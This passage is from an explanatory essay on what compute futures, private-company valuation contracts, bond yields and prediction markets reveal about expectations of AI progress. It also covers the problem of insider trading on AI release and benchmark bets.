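Sceptics object that computing isn't a commodity. Kelly Littlepage, whose company OneChronos is building a rival market, told Axios in *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* that it can't be stored or transported and that one unit doesn't substitute for another. The lack of storage would make futures prices more useful as forecasts. If gold for delivery next year became much more expensive than gold today, traders would buy some now and store it, so the two prices stay close whatever people expect. Nobody can store an unused hour on a chip, so the price for next year can follow the rents traders expect, apart from any premium that hedgers pay.

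Even a perfect forecast of chip rental prices would be hard to interpret as a forecast of AI progress. The price of renting an H100 may rise because new models have made it more valuable, or because a factory has failed to deliver newer chips. It may fall because demand has collapsed or because progress in chips has made the H100 obsolete, so a believer in an AI bubble and an accelerationist could both sell the same contract.

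### The value of a company

OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price when exchanges began to offer contracts on their value. One kind, the perpetual future, never expires, and regular payments between buyers and sellers keep its price close to a reference value. MNX's contracts expire at the end of 2027 and let people bet up to three times what they put down. If the company is still private then, the contracts settle on published valuations from funding rounds or on trading in existing shares. As a last resort, MNX can set the price itself, in which case the contract measures the exchange's own opinion of the company's value.

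These contracts can react to news within hours. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors. Astral Codex Ten describes how a perpetual future on Anthropic's value, traded on the exchange Ventuals, fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and was back at $550 billion a day or two later. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, had expected the designation to do more harm, and the prices more or less persuaded him otherwise. They were useful evidence about a company's prospects rather than about AI progress.

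A company's value can easily change for reasons other than the capability of its models. It may rise because a rival has done badly, or fall because five companies have equally good models and must compete on price. Fundraising can also raise a valuation. If a company worth $900 billion sells $30 billion of new shares, its valuation becomes $930 billion, although it has gained only cash.

### What bond prices imply

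Investors have far more money in government bonds than in all these contracts together. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that bond prices already contain a forecast of transformative AI, by which they mean AI that either raises economic growth to something like 30% a year or kills everyone. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what people know.) Their argument has six steps:

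1. The real interest rate is what lenders earn, after inflation, for postponing their spending.
2. People who expect to be vastly richer later have little reason to save now, and good reason to borrow.
3. People who expect everyone to die have little reason to save either.
4. In both cases lenders are scarcer and borrowers keener, so long-term real rates rise.
5. When they wrote, long-term real rates were low, at roughly 1.5% on thirty-year American government bonds.
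6. So bond traders don't expect transformative AI in the next few decades. If they are wrong, anyone who knows better can profit by betting that rates will rise.

The economics behind steps 2 to 4 is a standard formula,

r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of spending, γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If everybody expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%. If growth stayed at 2% and the risk of extinction was 10% a year, it would be 13%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish supported the link with data on inflation-linked bonds from several countries, where real rates were higher when people expected faster growth.

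The argument doesn't depend on who is right about AI, because the accelerationists' hopes and their opponents' fears move the rate in the same direction. For the same reason, the rate can't settle their disagreement. A rise would show that investors expected enormous change, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad.

The formula also makes the forecast look more precise than it is, because investors are uncertain about when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose they think it has a probability p of arriving before a bond pays out in T years, and a dollar would be worth almost nothing to them if it did. The bond is then worth only (1 − p) times what it otherwise would be, which raises its yearly return by about −ln(1 − p) / T.

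| Chance of transformative AI before the bond pays | Rise in a 10-year rate | Rise in a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would be hard to miss in real interest rates, but the effect of a 20% chance within thirty years could easily be lost among the effects of central banks and government debt. The real rate on thirty-year American bonds rose by about one percentage point between early 2023 and 2025. On this arithmetic, a 26% chance of transformative AI would explain the whole rise, but heavier government borrowing could explain it just as well.

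In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined US bond yields around the main AI model releases of 2023 and 2024, since a release is news about AI and mostly not about government debt. If new models made investors expect transformative AI sooner, yields should have risen. Instead, long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple economic model, that means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes had become less likely. Perhaps the AI models disappointed them. But there were few major releases in those two years, and other news in the following weeks may also have moved yields.

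One objection to the argument is that workers who expect AI to take their jobs should save more, not less, which would lower interest rates. These workers wouldn't expect to share in economic growth, even if it averaged 30% a year. Another objection is that bond prices could stay wrong for years. An investor who is sure that AI will arrive in fifteen years can bet against long-term bonds today, but she may wait a decade for others to agree, and she pays to hold the position all that time. The efficient market hypothesis holds best when mispricing is corrected before the person betting on it runs out of money or patience. It is therefore safer to conclude that most bond investors weren't acting on a belief in imminent transformative AI than that they had considered the idea and rejected it.

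Chow, Halperin and Mazlish preferred interest rates to share prices because faster growth has opposing effects on share prices. It raises future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes a given future profit worth less today. If γ is 1, the two effects roughly cancel across the stock market. A particular company's share price reflects how much investors expect that company to benefit from AI. Nvidia's price could rise sharply because investors expect a few very profitable years of chip sales, even if they don't expect AGI to follow.

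### People who already know

Release dates and test scores are specific facts, which makes them easy to verify but also easy for insiders to trade on. Hundreds of employees may know when a model will come out, and the people who run a benchmark see its results before anyone else does. A question such as whether humanity will survive until 2100 doesn't have this problem, because nobody has inside information about it.

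In December 2025 traders noticed that the Polymarket account AlphaRaccoon had made about $1 million betting on Google's list of the year's most-searched people. The same account had reportedly made about $150,000 earlier by betting on the release of Google's Gemini 3. The bets alone don't prove that its owner had a source at Google, though winning both by luck would be unusual. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Wired also cited the data company Unusual Whales, which had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on events connected with OpenAI. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history had bet about $309,000 on the right outcome. That cluster is striking, although a search for suspicious winners will always catch some honest ones.

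According to Astral Codex Ten, insider trading is bad for other traders but "should only increase accuracy". That is usually right for a single price. The leak of the extinction statement on Manifold showed strangers that something was coming, though the price settled near 50%.

But insiders also make everyone else more reluctant to trade. Suppose a trader offers to buy or sell YES on a release that has a 50% chance of happening, and one in five of the people who accept her offers already knows whether it will. The others buy and sell at random. When somebody buys from her, the chance of YES rises to 60%, because the insiders buy only when they know that the release will happen. When somebody sells to her, it falls to 40%. To avoid losing money, she must charge at least 60 cents for YES and pay at most 40 cents for it. If half of her customers were insiders, she would have to charge 75 cents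 and pay 25. Few hedgers would accept those terms, so the contracts that most need outside money may fail to attract it.

Insiders can also influence the outcomes they bet on. An employee who has bet on a best-model contract may be able to delay a release past the end of the month, and a company could hold back a test result. Someone betting on AGI by 2030 can't influence the outcome this way. Insiders also know mostly about the next few weeks. An engineer who has seen next month's benchmark score can trade until the contract's price is almost perfectly accurate, but she may be only slightly better than an outsider at predicting what AI will be able to do in 2030.
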